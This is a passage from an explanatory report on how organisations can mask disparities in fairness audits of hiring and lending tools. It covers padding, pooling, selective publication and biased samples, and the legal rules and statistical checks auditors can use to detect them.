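Pooling can also bring a group under the 2% limit. If 30 of an employer's 1,000 applicants are Native American, the group is 3% of the data and the auditor must include it. If the auditor adds 9,000 applicants from other employers, 90 of them Native American, the group's share falls to 1.2%.

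The calculation excludes candidates whose sex or race is unknown. The summary must include the number of these candidates, but need not include how many of them the tool selected. The city also bars auditors from inferring the missing information, whereas the Meta settlement relies on estimates of race. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 20 candidates is unknown. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45/120 and the ratio would be 0.75. If the tool selected all 20 women instead, the ratio would be 1.08.

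### What employers have published

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Of the reports, 75% used historical data, 16% used test data, and 9% did not make the type of data clear.

Some of the test data could not have revealed bias in the tool. In at least one audit, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. If such scores are unrelated to group, about half of each group will score above the median, whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate. Using such data has the same effect as padding with invented records, and the rule sets no standard that would exclude it. The study does not show that anyone meant to mislead.

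Pooling made the audits based on historical data hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Several employers seemed to report results from the same analysis, which pooling could explain. The choice of period also varied. Among the 13 reports with versions for both 2023 and 2024, some appeared to use data from the same period in both versions, while others added newer data or replaced the old.

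Despite this freedom, 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios were for race, or for race and sex combined. Evidently, employers often either did not use their choices to raise every ratio to 0.8, or tried and failed.

Missing demographic data could conceal more disparities. Of the audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some candidates, and in several, these candidates far outnumbered those included. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each group's ratio could go if all the unknown candidates belonged to that group and the tool had rejected them. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure was 28% if the unknown candidates had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

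Employers may also select which audits the public sees. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of how employers responded to the law, searched company websites and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates among 267 employers, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. In the 13 distinct reports that Gerchick and colleagues attribute to *Null Compliance*, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. This is compatible with the finding that half of all audits have at least one low ratio. If each ratio had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 20 independent ratios would have a 56% chance of including at least one below that level.

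In the 267-employer search, the researchers suspected that employers post favourable audits and withhold the others. They cited forthcoming research in which many hiring tools fell below 0.8, and reasoned that lawyers might consider a missing audit less risky than published evidence for a lawsuit. This motive is plausible, but nobody has compared the posted audits with the withheld ones. An employer without a posted audit may also be obeying the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Outsiders cannot see which employers use tools in these ways.

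### Enforcement in New York

Two years of enforcement produced little evidence either way. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, 75% never reached the department responsible. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints in that period.

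According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 17 potential problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts bias audits under the law. A potential problem with data could be a missing explanation or an unsuitable sample, so the total is not a count of manipulated audits.

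The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including closer reviews of bias audits and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Favourable samples are most likely to escape notice in this way, because a rejected candidate sees only the published table and has no reason to suspect the data behind it.

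The city's priorities seem to have shifted during 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. Algorithmic decision-making is among the commissioner's early priorities. In May a council member proposed an office within the department to handle complaints about AI. The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees. None of these measures changes which records an employer may give its auditor.

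### Who counts as an applicant in US employment law

New York's impact ratio follows the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 and which are the source of the four-fifths rule. Under them, an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact must show that the procedure is job-related or change it. New York only requires employers to publish the ratio, so a low ratio has more serious consequences under federal law.

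The Guidelines also set tighter limits on excluding small groups and using outside data. An employer should check every group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or of its own relevant workforce. Unlike New York's 2% limit, this one does not depend on the audit data, so adding records cannot push a group below it. If the employer's figures show adverse impact but are based on numbers too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider evidence from elsewhere. That evidence must come from a procedure used in the same way and in similar circumstances, whereas New York lets employers pool data from unrelated jobs.

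The selection rate also depends on who counts as an applicant. Under the agencies' 1979 guidance, an applicant is someone who has shown an interest in being considered for a job, though the precise definition depends on how the employer recruits. Someone who withdraws no longer counts. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a driving job, and the employer hires 20 men and 10 women, a rate of 10% for each group. If all the women but only half of the men have the required licence, the rate among licensed applicants is 20% for men and 10% for women.

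In 2005 the Labor Department adopted a narrower definition of online applicants for federal contractors, which counted only people with the basic qualifications for the job. That definition would have removed the unlicensed men and exposed the gap. It could also hide a gap if a qualification were unnecessary and excluded more women than men. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the definition.

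The agency also needs to know how the applicant pool was formed to apply the Guidelines' exceptions for atypical pools and for groups the employer has discouraged from applying, and a table of selection rates does not include that information.

### Why a balanced final result was not a defence

Another exception in the Guidelines could help an employer hide a disparity. If the whole selection process has no adverse impact, the agencies usually will not examine its separate steps. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), the US Supreme Court decided that this "bottom line" approach did not protect an employer from a lawsuit.

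Connecticut required state employees to pass a written test to be considered for permanent promotion to supervisor. Those who passed then went through a further selection process.

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
| Won promotion | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) |

Black candidates passed the test at 0.68 times the rate of white candidates. They were ultimately promoted at a higher rate than white candidates, and the state argued that this was a complete defense to the discrimination claim. The Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, protects each person's opportunity to compete, and promoting other Black employees did not give that opportunity to those the test had eliminated. The state could still defend the test by showing that it was related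 to the job.

Justice Powell, dissenting, objected that disparate impact is a claim about groups. If group figures are enough to establish the harm, he argued, the group's final result should be enough to refute it. The majority answered that group figures help identify an unfair barrier, but the claim still belongs to the person the barrier stops.

Connecticut made the promotions more than a year after the employees sued and about a month before the trial. The promotions were real, not padding, and the Court did not base its decision on a finding that the state had made them to win the case. The ruling removed the advantage such timing could bring. It also means an auditor needs a separate table for each pass-or-fail step, because a table of applicants and final promotions would have shown no disadvantage to Black candidates.

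### Federal enforcement since 2025

Federal agencies have since largely withdrawn from disparate-impact cases. An executive order of April 23, 2025 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give enforcement low priority. The EEOC then moved to close, by the end of September 2025, complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against practices with a disparate impact in programmes it funds.

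Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring these claims themselves. A plaintiff whose case reaches discovery can obtain the employer's own records, so the evidence need not be limited to a favourable published sample. But a rejected applicant must first suspect a problem, and then find the money for lawyers and statisticians.

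Ogletree, a law firm that represents employers, warns that a disparate-impact amendment to New York State's human rights law makes it riskier to keep using a tool after an audit shows a disparity. The amendment may therefore encourage employers to fix their tools, but it also gives them a stronger reason to want a favourable audit.

### Test data under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the data directly. It classes most AI tools for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The provider of such a tool, usually the company that develops it, must use training, validation and test data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data's statistical properties must also suit the people on whom customers will use the tool. The provider has to document where the data came from and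 how it selected them, and examine them for likely biases.

This would rule out some of what New York permits. Random scores are unlikely to count as relevant test data for a hiring tool, and a provider that left out data from a region where it planned to sell the tool would struggle to justify calling the remaining data representative. However, the Act sets no numerical test for representativeness and no minimum fairness ratio.

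The provider also assesses its own hiring and credit tools and declares that they conform to the Act, without an outside auditor. National authorities can later demand the documentation and, if they need it, the training, validation and test data. This power is stronger than that of New York's auditors, but it has an effect only if an authority decides to use it. The duty also concerns data that the provider tests before selling the tool. A bank or employer that uses the tool must ensure that any input data it controls are suitable, but the Act does not require it to publish selection rates for its real decisions.

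Under the 2024 text, these duties apply to hiring and credit tools from August 2, 2026, and to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. The original dates hold unless the EU has enacted that postponement. Tools already on the market at the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by a later deadline.

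## Why equal rates can leave unequal treatment in place

Equal selection rates can help nobody, even when the auditor's records are complete and accurate. Demographic parity only requires two groups to have the same selection rate. In lending, it does not determine how many people get a loan, how carefully the lender chooses them, or how the lender treats subgroups within each group.

### Four routes to a zero gap

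Suppose, as before, that half of the lender's 400 applicants in each group are creditworthy and that 80% of its borrowers in each group repay. The lender could report a zero gap in at least four ways:

- It could pad group A's records with 400 invented refusals.
- It could level down by withdrawing 100 of group A's 200 approvals at random.
- It could approve 100 more people at random from the 300 it refused in group B. Only 120 of the 300 are creditworthy, so about 40 of the new borrowers would repay.
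- It could reassess those 300 people carefully and approve the 100 who seem most likely to repay. If its judgment is as good as for its existing loans, 80 of them will.

| | Now | Padding | Levelling down | 100 more at random | 100 more after assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real approvals, A and B | 200 and 100 | 200 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 200 and 200 | 200 and 200 |
| Reported gap | 25 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
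| Who gains a loan | – | Nobody | Nobody | 100 people in B | 100 people in B |
| Who loses a loan | – | Nobody | 100 people in A | Nobody | Nobody |
| Group A borrowers who repay | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Group B borrowers who repay | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Share of creditworthy applicants approved, A and B | 80% and 40% | 80% and 40% | 40% and 40% | 80% and 60% | 80% and 80% |

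Only padding is masking, because it leaves the real approval rates at 50% and 25%. The other three routes equalise the rates by changing real decisions, but their results are very different. Levelling down denies loans to 80 people who would have repaid them. Random approval gives loans to 60 people who cannot repay, and defaulting may leave them worse off than being refused.

Checking equalized odds would reveal the random approvals, because group B's true and false positive rates would be 60% and 40%, against 80% and 20% for group A. It would not reveal the levelling down, which gives both groups rates of 40% and 10%, or the padding, if the lender chose the invented applicants' true outcomes to make the rates equal. An auditor needs the number of real people approved in each group, before and after the change, to tell the four routes apart.

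### Careless selection

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues warned in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) that an organisation can satisfy demographic parity, which they call statistical parity, and still choose the wrong people. In one of their examples, the most talented students in one group go into science and engineering, while the most talented in the other go into finance. An employer that doesn't know this looks for talent among people with a background in economics. It can hire the same share of each group and still miss the first group's best candidates. The employer errs by ignoring group membership, so hiding that information would not help.

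Another example from Dwork and colleagues involves malice, like that of the employer mentioned earlier who hires women at random and later points to their poor record. The lender's random approvals would produce this kind of record without malice. Group B's repayment rate would be 60% and group A's 80%, so a manager who saw only those figures might conclude that group B was a worse risk, although half of each group is creditworthy. Dwork and colleagues mention that something similar apparently happens in hiring, where some firms make sure to interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest.

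Careless selection can also result from a lack of data. In *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, Foulds and Pan quote a paper in which Moritz Hardt and two co-authors point out that a model with little or no training data on one group may select that group's members more or less at random. They also quote a 2016 blog post in which Hardt called any paper that adopts demographic parity as a general measure of fairness "fundamentally flawed".

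Dwork and colleagues proposed a different standard, individual fairness, which requires an organisation to treat similar people similarly. For a yes-or-no decision about two people x and y, one version of the rule is:

|P(x is approved) − P(y is approved)| ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures, from 0 to 1, how much the two people differ in ways that matter to the decision. Two equally creditworthy applicants have a distance of zero, so they must have the same chance of a loan. The random approvals break this rule, because a creditworthy applicant has an 80% chance in group A and a 60% chance in group B.

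Someone has to define the distance, which Dwork and colleagues call one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could propose it and that the public should be able to debate it. Even with a perfect measure of distance, the rule would not stop the lender from levelling down, because a lender that refused everyone would treat similar people identically.

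### Levelling down

Meta's housing settlement left room for levelling down, and common methods for making models fairer often produce it. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that this happens because parity doesn't specify what the equal rate should be. A model satisfies demographic parity if it approves the same share of both groups, whether that share is 0%, 100% or anything in between. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) gives a small example of two models with identical accuracy and fairness scores, although one accepts a third of people and the other two-thirds.

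Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the fairness target. This favours taking approvals away from the better-off group. Suppose a model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, p, and the lender approves everyone above 50%. Refusing someone is a mistake with probability p, and approving them is a mistake with probability 1 − p. Approving someone the model would have refused therefore adds 1 − 2p expected mistakes. That is 0.02 for someone with a 49% chance of repaying, but 0.2 for someone with a 40% chance.

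Changing the decisions closest to the threshold therefore adds the fewest expected mistakes. Suppose the applicants on either side of it are a tenth of a percentage point apart: 49.9%, 49.8% and so on below, and 50.1%, 50.2% and so on above. To approve 100 more people in group B, the lender has to lower that group's threshold to 40%, which adds about ten expected mistakes. If it instead approves 50 more people in group B and refuses 50 it would have approved in group A, it adds about five. Both options produce parity, so maximising accuracy means refusing those 50 people in group A. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that adjusting both groups in this way is optimal whenever the model's confidence scores are accurate.

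They also found the pattern in practice when they ran Fairlearn's introductory example on a standard income dataset, with a slightly more flexible model. For each of the three metrics they tried (demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates), the software raised the rate for the disadvantaged group and lowered it for the other. A developer who looked only at the gap would not have noticed the losses.

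Whether those losses are objectionable depends on how many loans the lender can fund. If it has money for only 300, it can't approve 50 more people in group B without refusing 50 in group A, and the change is a transfer. If it has money for 350, the losses in group A help nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to the second kind of loss. They note that a model normally has no information about how much there is to share out. Their clearest case is cancer screening, where missing more cancers among white patients doesn't help find more among Black patients.

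Courts have sometimes accepted levelling down. When Jackson, Mississippi was required to desegregate its public swimming pools, it closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1971. The closure gave Black residents no pool to use and made clear that the city was unwilling to share. Levelling down can also help a disadvantaged group. Benton County, Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the validity of the state's marriage law was in dispute, as a temporary step towards extending marriage to same-sex couples. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such a purpose can justify levelling down, but find that people who build fair models rarely offer one.

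Their alternative is to require a minimum selection rate for every group instead of equal rates. If the minimum is 50%, group A already meets it and the lender has to approve 100 more people in group B. Withdrawing loans from group A would only make group A fall below the minimum. On the income data, this approach raised women's selection rate to the men's level without lowering the men's, although it reduced accuracy more than the usual method did. The results come from the data used to fit the models, so they show that levelling up is possible but not how well it would work on new people.

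A minimum rate would also block one form of padding, because adding 400 refusals to group A would lower its rate to 25%, well below the minimum. The lender could still pass by adding 200 invented approvals to group B or by approving real applicants at random.

### Where demographic parity still has a use

Demographic parity still has value despite these objections, mainly because it does not rely on past judgments about who deserved the positive decision. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend it when flawed or biased measurement makes those judgments untrustworthy. Even Mittelstadt and colleagues consider it appropriate for hiring, lending and education if the historical data are likely to be prejudiced and there is no agreed way to establish who was qualified.

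Foulds and Pan give the example of St George's, a medical school that developed a program in the late 1970s and early 1980s to screen applicants. The school adjusted the program until its results had a correlation of more than 90% with the selection panel's scores. In copying the panel, the program reduced the chance of an interview for women and members of racial minorities.

Metrics that rely on a "true" outcome can miss unequal treatment when the recorded outcomes are themselves biased. Suppose a panel invites 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 equally good women, and a program copies every decision. If an auditor treats the panel's decisions as the true outcomes, the program has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for both sexes, so it satisfies equalized odds. A demographic parity check would show the 20-point gap in invitation rates.

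Dwork and colleagues also saw a use for parity, because individual fairness gives little protection to a group that differs greatly from the rest of the population. In their example, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. A hostile lender could show everyone with a low score an advert designed to drive them away. The lender would treat people with similar scores alike, but would lose 90% of its potential minority customers and only 10% of the others.

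For cases like this, they suggest enforcing parity while limiting careless selection. The organisation matches minority members with majority members so that the total distance between matches is as small as possible, then treats each minority member like their match. If only credit score matters, the strongest applicants in one group are matched with the strongest in the other. A lender following this procedure could not fill its quota by picking group B applicants at random.

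When the cause of a disparity is unknown, Foulds and Pan argue for reducing it if there is good reason to suspect injustice and no evidence of a legitimate cause. They reason that a mistaken correction burdens the advantaged group, which usually has more resources to bear it, while leaving an unjust disparity alone burdens the disadvantaged group. The argument is weaker for loans, because a careless correction can also hurt the people it should help. In the lender's case, all 60 new borrowers who cannot repay belong to group B.

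They respond to the worry about careless selection by saying that developers who consider such a model harmful can choose not to build it. They expect the vast majority of fairness work to be done in good faith. This reply is reasonable when a developer wants to repair a model, but it offers an auditor little protection when the party being audited wants to avoid an investigation.

Levelling down can happen in good faith too. When tuning a model, Foulds and Pan usually make the gap as small as they can while keeping accuracy at or above a set level, such as 95% of the original model's. Mittelstadt and colleagues blame a similar combination of goals for levelling down, so a developer who uses this method should also check each group's rate.

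### Disparities that cancel out between subgroups

An overall comparison can mislead even if the organisation chooses carefully and makes no one worse off. In the fall of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a higher share of men than women to graduate study. But more than half of its departments admitted a higher share of women. Women had applied more often to the selective departments. Foulds and Pan advise measuring parity within departments in such cases.

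Conversely, overall parity can conceal unequal treatment. A model that selected every Black man and every white woman, but no Black women or white men, could have a selection rate of 50% for each race and each sex.

Yang and colleagues show how a more elaborate version can arise when an organisation pursues an ordinary goal under a rule about averages. In their example, a university with two departments wants as many of its admitted students as possible to graduate. It may treat departments differently, but must not favour either of two groups, here called C and D, within a department. Scaled up to 1,500 applicants, the admissions policy in their example looks like this:

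| | Group C: applicants | Group C: admitted | Group D: applicants | Group D: admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 900 | 0 (0%) |
| Department 2 | 400 | 0 (0%) | 100 | 100 (100%) |
| Both departments | 500 | 50 (10%) | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |

The university admits 10% of each group, so demographic parity holds. Yet department 1 admits nobody from group D, and department 2 admits nobody from group C.

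A regulator who knew about the departments might try a more careful test. It would subtract group C's admission rate from group D's in each department, then average the differences according to how many people applied there:

(1,000/1,500) × (0% − 50%) + (500/1,500) × (100% − 0%) = 0

The university passes this test too, although other policies could pass one test and fail the other. Both tests miss the unequal treatment here because group D's disadvantage in one department offsets its advantage in the other.

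The university has a reason to adopt this policy. In department 1, half of the students from either group would graduate. In department 2, a quarter of the students from group C and all of those from group D would graduate. The policy therefore produces 25 + 100 = 125 graduates from 150 admissions, a graduation rate of 83%. If the university treated both groups alike within each department, the best possible rate would be 50%, or 75 graduates.

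It could reach 100% by admitting only group D's applicants to department 2, but the average difference would then be 33 points and the regulator would notice. Admitting 50 members of group C to department 1 brings the average back to zero. Fifty places are enough because group C has only 100 applicants to department 1, and that department has two-thirds of all applicants and therefore two-thirds of the weight in the average.

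This can happen without anyone planning it. Yang and colleagues prove that a system which maximises a reward under a rule about the average will almost always treat groups unequally within some departments or other categories. Unequal treatment brings no gain only if every category has the same mix of groups and category makes no difference to a person's likely outcome. In most organisations, at least one of these conditions will fail.

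An auditor can find the problem by testing each category separately, but this takes more data than testing the average. A thousand decisions spread evenly over 20 categories leave only 50 in each.

Yang and colleagues simulated parole policies using the COMPAS data on US defendants. Each policy had to release at least 10% of people while minimising reoffending within two years. They divided defendants into categories by age, sex, previous record and seriousness of the charge, and compared three policies. One treated minority and other defendants alike within each category, one used minority status freely, and one only had to avoid an average difference between the two groups. They counted how many decisions an auditor would need for a statistical test to reject each policy.

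A test of the average almost immediately rejected the policy that used minority status freely, but the policy with offsetting disparities lasted about as long as the one that treated the groups alike. When the auditor also tested each category, the offsetting policy still lasted more than twice as long as the one that used minority status freely, and the difference grew with the number of categories. The offsetting policy also accumulated the most unfairness before the tests rejected it. The policies were simulated, so the results are evidence about the tests, not about how any parole board behaves.

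Yang and colleagues conclude that a regulator should restrict the decision rule instead of relying on averages of past decisions. A regulator who could read the university's rule would see that department 2 admits everyone from group D and nobody from group C, without having to infer this from thousands of decisions. The regulator would still have to decide which differences between applicants are legitimate. The approach is also hard to apply to human decisions, where there may be no written rule to inspect, or to a model whose owner keeps it secret. In those cases, testing within categories is still the best option, even if it is slow.

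### Telling mitigation from masking

When an organisation reports that its gap has closed, an auditor can first check whether any real person's decision changed as a result. For a new model, the auditor can run the old and new versions on the same applicants and compare the decisions person by person. If the approvals match, applicants are being treated as they were before, and the gap closed only because the records changed.

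The auditor should count changes in both directions for each group. An increase from 100 to 200 approvals in group B could mean 100 new approvals and no losses, or 150 new approvals and 50 new refusals. *When mitigating bias is unfair* cites research suggesting that efforts to close a gap between men and women may neglect some subgroups, such as older people. Comparing totals would not show who gained and who lost. Repayment or job performance can later show whether the organisation chose the additional people carefully, but the auditor may have to wait years for this evidence.

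Parity also has to hold for people who were not in the data used to build or adjust the model. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a review of fairness methods in computer vision that found none of the published approaches it examined had used separate data to measure error rates. The models were flexible enough to make no errors on their training data, so their error rates on that data did not indicate how they would perform on new images. On new data, most of the methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

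The auditor should also repeat the comparison within the subgroups that matter, such as departments, types of loan, or combinations of race and sex. The auditor should name these subgroups, like any others, before seeing the results.

These checks also settle the status of reweighting, a common technique that superficially resembles padding. Before training a model, the developer gives some records more weight than others so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data. Each record's weight is:

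weight = (share of all records in its group × share of all records with its outcome) / share of all records with both

If the lender uses its past approvals as the outcome, the weights are as follows.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 200 | 0.75 | 150 |
| Group A, refused | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Group B, approved | 100 | 1.5 | 150 |
| Group B, refused | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |

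Both groups now have an approval rate of 150/400, or 37.5%. If the lender gave an auditor this weighted table as evidence of parity, that would be masking, because counting each of group B's approvals one and a half times has the same effect as adding copies of them and changes no applicant's decision.

If the lender instead trains a new model on the weighted records and uses it to make lending decisions, different people may get loans. The auditor can check this by ignoring the weights and counting the new model's decision on each real applicant once. If the gap is narrower in that count, the lender has reduced the disparity. The same reasoning applies when a developer adds invented or duplicated records to the training data but leaves them out of the audit.

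Mittelstadt and colleagues tested reweighting on a German credit dataset, using an example from IBM's fairness toolkit. The selection rate rose for women and fell for men, so the technique changed the model's decisions, partly by levelling down. But some of the toolkit's other examples did not improve fairness even on their own training data. It is therefore necessary to count the decisions even when a developer says it has applied a fairness method.

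## Checking that the audited sample is representative

Counting real decisions works only if the auditor has a representative sample of them. The strongest safeguard against a favourable sample is for the auditor to draw the sample from a complete log of decisions. If that isn't possible, the auditee can commit to its records before the audit, or the auditor can match rows to an independent source, remove duplicates, or test a submitted sample against the full data.

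### Letting the auditor draw the sample

If the auditor picks applicants at random from the lender's log, the lender can't leave out refusals that look bad or redraw the sample until it looks good.

Financial auditors have long had rules for choosing samples. The PCAOB, the US body that oversees auditors of public companies, requires in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, that every item have an opportunity to be selected. The Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, has a similar rule and makes the auditor responsible for choosing a large enough sample.

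The EU applies the same principle to very large online platforms and search engines. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436*, the auditor must choose the sample size and method "without interference by the audited provider" and justify the choice in the audit report. The sample must represent the whole audited period, and each period starts where the last one ended, so a platform cannot leave out a period with poor results. Even unintentional omissions count as misstatements. An auditor with reasonable doubts about a platform's data must adapt the audit methods to get reliable evidence.

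These audits check whether platforms meet their legal duties. They don't check fairness metrics, and the platform still selects and hires the auditor. But the sampling rule would work equally well in audits of lending and hiring.

The auditor needs the whole log to draw the sample, or at least a numbered list of decisions from which to request files. If some of the requested files are missing, the auditor asks, under *AS 2315*, whether the conclusion would change if the missing items were all bad, and if so, considers other ways to get the evidence. Suppose group A's approval rate is 50%. The auditor requests 100 files from group B, but the lender finds only 80, of which 38 are approvals. The approval rate among those 80 is 47.5%, and its ratio to group A's rate is 0.95. If the 20 missing files were all refusals, the rate would be 38% and the ratio 0.76, so the auditor should not accept the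 0.95. The auditor also has to consider whether the reason the files are missing casts doubt on the managers' integrity.

Random sampling cannot correct an incomplete log. If the lender has already deleted 200 of group B's refusals, the auditor's sample will show approval rates of about 50% for both groups.

### Committing to records before the audit

A commitment fixes a lender's records before the lender knows which ones the auditor will check. The lender could send the auditor a copy of its log every night, but that would expose every applicant's data. With a cryptographic commitment, a program instead combines each record with random numbers and converts the result into a short string of characters, and the auditor receives only the string. The string reveals nothing about the record, and nobody can later produce a different record that matches it.

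In OATH, the audit system that Franzese and colleagues propose, the applicant's software makes the commitment. It combines the application and the decision in one string and sends that to the auditor. At the audit, the lender submits its list of applications and decisions in encrypted form and proves that the gap is small enough. The auditor then selects n records at random from each group, and the lender must prove that each one matches its commitment. If the lender altered records to change the reported gap by ε, the chance of catching it is at least:

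1 − (1 − ε/2)^n

The formula halves ε because the lender can split the change between the two groups. For example, the lender could remove a 10-point gap by altering 5% of the records in each group.

| Change in the reported gap | Records to check in each group for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 25 points | 35 |
| 5 points | 182 |
| 1 point | 919 |

These numbers don't depend on how many applications the lender handles. In tests with a simple model, Franzese and colleagues checked 3,800 records from each group in about 83 minutes on a laptop. The commitment step took about a quarter of a second per application.

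A commitment shows that a record has not changed, but not that it was genuine when committed. OATH assumes that nobody can create fake applicants. A lender that could create them might submit 400 clearly unqualified applications to itself and refuse them all, and the auditor would see 400 valid commitments.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, warn that a commitment offers little protection if the company already knows the audit data when it commits, and that a proof covers only the data in the audit. They rate OATH, which audits real clients' applications, as resilient to forged data.

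### Matching rows to an independent source

To find invented records, the auditor picks rows from the log and looks for each one in a source that the lender does not control. To find omitted records, the auditor has to start from an outside source and look for its records in the log. *AS 2315* gives the example of a company that leaves sales out of its accounts. An auditor who examines the recorded sales will not find the missing ones, but can check shipping documents for shipments with no recorded sale.

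Large manipulations are easy to find this way. If 400 of the lender's 1,200 rows are invented refusals, the chance that 20 randomly chosen rows are all genuine is (2/3)^20, or about 0.03%. If the lender instead deleted 200 of its 800 applications, 20 chosen at random from an outside source that lists all 800 will include at least one missing from the log 99.7% of the time. But if only 3% of the rows are false, the auditor needs to check about 100 for a 95% chance of finding one.

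The method depends on someone else having kept a record, as the courts did for Connecticut's traffic tickets. A lender's approvals are fairly easy to verify, because each should have led to a payment. A refusal may leave no outside trace except a credit bureau's record of the lender's enquiry or the applicant's own emails. This makes invented refusals harder to expose than invented approvals. The auditor will also miss any application that neither source recorded, and may miss errors if one source copied its data from the other.

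### Removing duplicates

Matching rows to an outside source can miss duplicates, so the auditor should also look for repeated personal identifiers. In the earlier example, where the lender listed each of group B's 100 approvals three times, removing the copies returns the group's approval rate from 50% to 25%.

The auditor should run this check on the whole log, because a small sample can easily miss duplicates. A random sample of 20 of group B's 600 rows would include two copies of the same approval only about 27% of the time.

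The equivalent check for adverts is to count unique viewers, but Meta's reviewer did not have the data to do this. Even counting accounts would count a person with two accounts twice. Removing duplicates also does not exclude an invented person who appears only once.

### What representativeness tests compare

If the auditee chooses the sample, someone with the full data can still test whether the sample resembles the full data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* assigns this test to a supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator, which can demand the full data and check the sample that the auditee gave the auditor.

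The authority first measures how far the sample is from the full data. Four common measures are:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares running totals. At every income level, for example, it takes the share of people in the sample who earn that much or less, and the same share in the full data. The result is the largest difference between the two.
- The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to turn one set of records into the other. Effort means the share of records that have to change multiplied by how far they change, so altering an income by $50,000 counts for more than altering it by $1,000.
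- The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares how common each type of record is in the sample and in the full data. It takes no account of how similar two types are, and it is infinite if the sample contains a type that the full data lack.
- The maximum mean discrepancy compares average similarities. It uses how alike the sample's records are to each other, how alike the full data's records are to each other, and how alike the records are across the two sets. In a representative sample, the three averages are nearly the same.

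Even a random sample differs a little from the full data. The authority can therefore draw many random samples of the same size and measure each one's distance from the full data. The submitted sample fails if it is farther from the full data than 95% of them.

The lender's first hand-picked sample, with 20 approvals and 20 refusals from each group, shows how this works.

| | Share of the full data | Share of the hand-picked sample |
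|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 25% | 25% |
| Group A, refused | 25% | 25% |
| Group B, approved | 12.5% | 25% |
| Group B, refused | 37.5% | 25% |

To find the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the authority multiplies each sample share by the natural logarithm of (sample share / full share) and adds up the results. Group A's rows contribute nothing because their shares match:

0.25 × ln(0.25/0.125) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.375) = 0.072

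About 95% of random samples of 80 records have a divergence below 0.044, so the hand-picked sample, with a divergence of 0.072, fails the check. A sample of 40 records in the same proportions would have the same divergence but would pass, because the limit for that size is about 0.093.

### How well the tests worked

Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) found in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* that a deliberately chosen subset of records can show a small demographic parity gap and still be very hard to distinguish from a representative sample.

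*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* reports a broader experiment with seven datasets: Adult (a standard dataset on US incomes), five others about the US population, and a set of artificial bank fraud records. A neural network made the decisions. The full data contained 5,000 people for Adult and 20,000 for each of the others, and each sample contained 10% or 20% of the full data.

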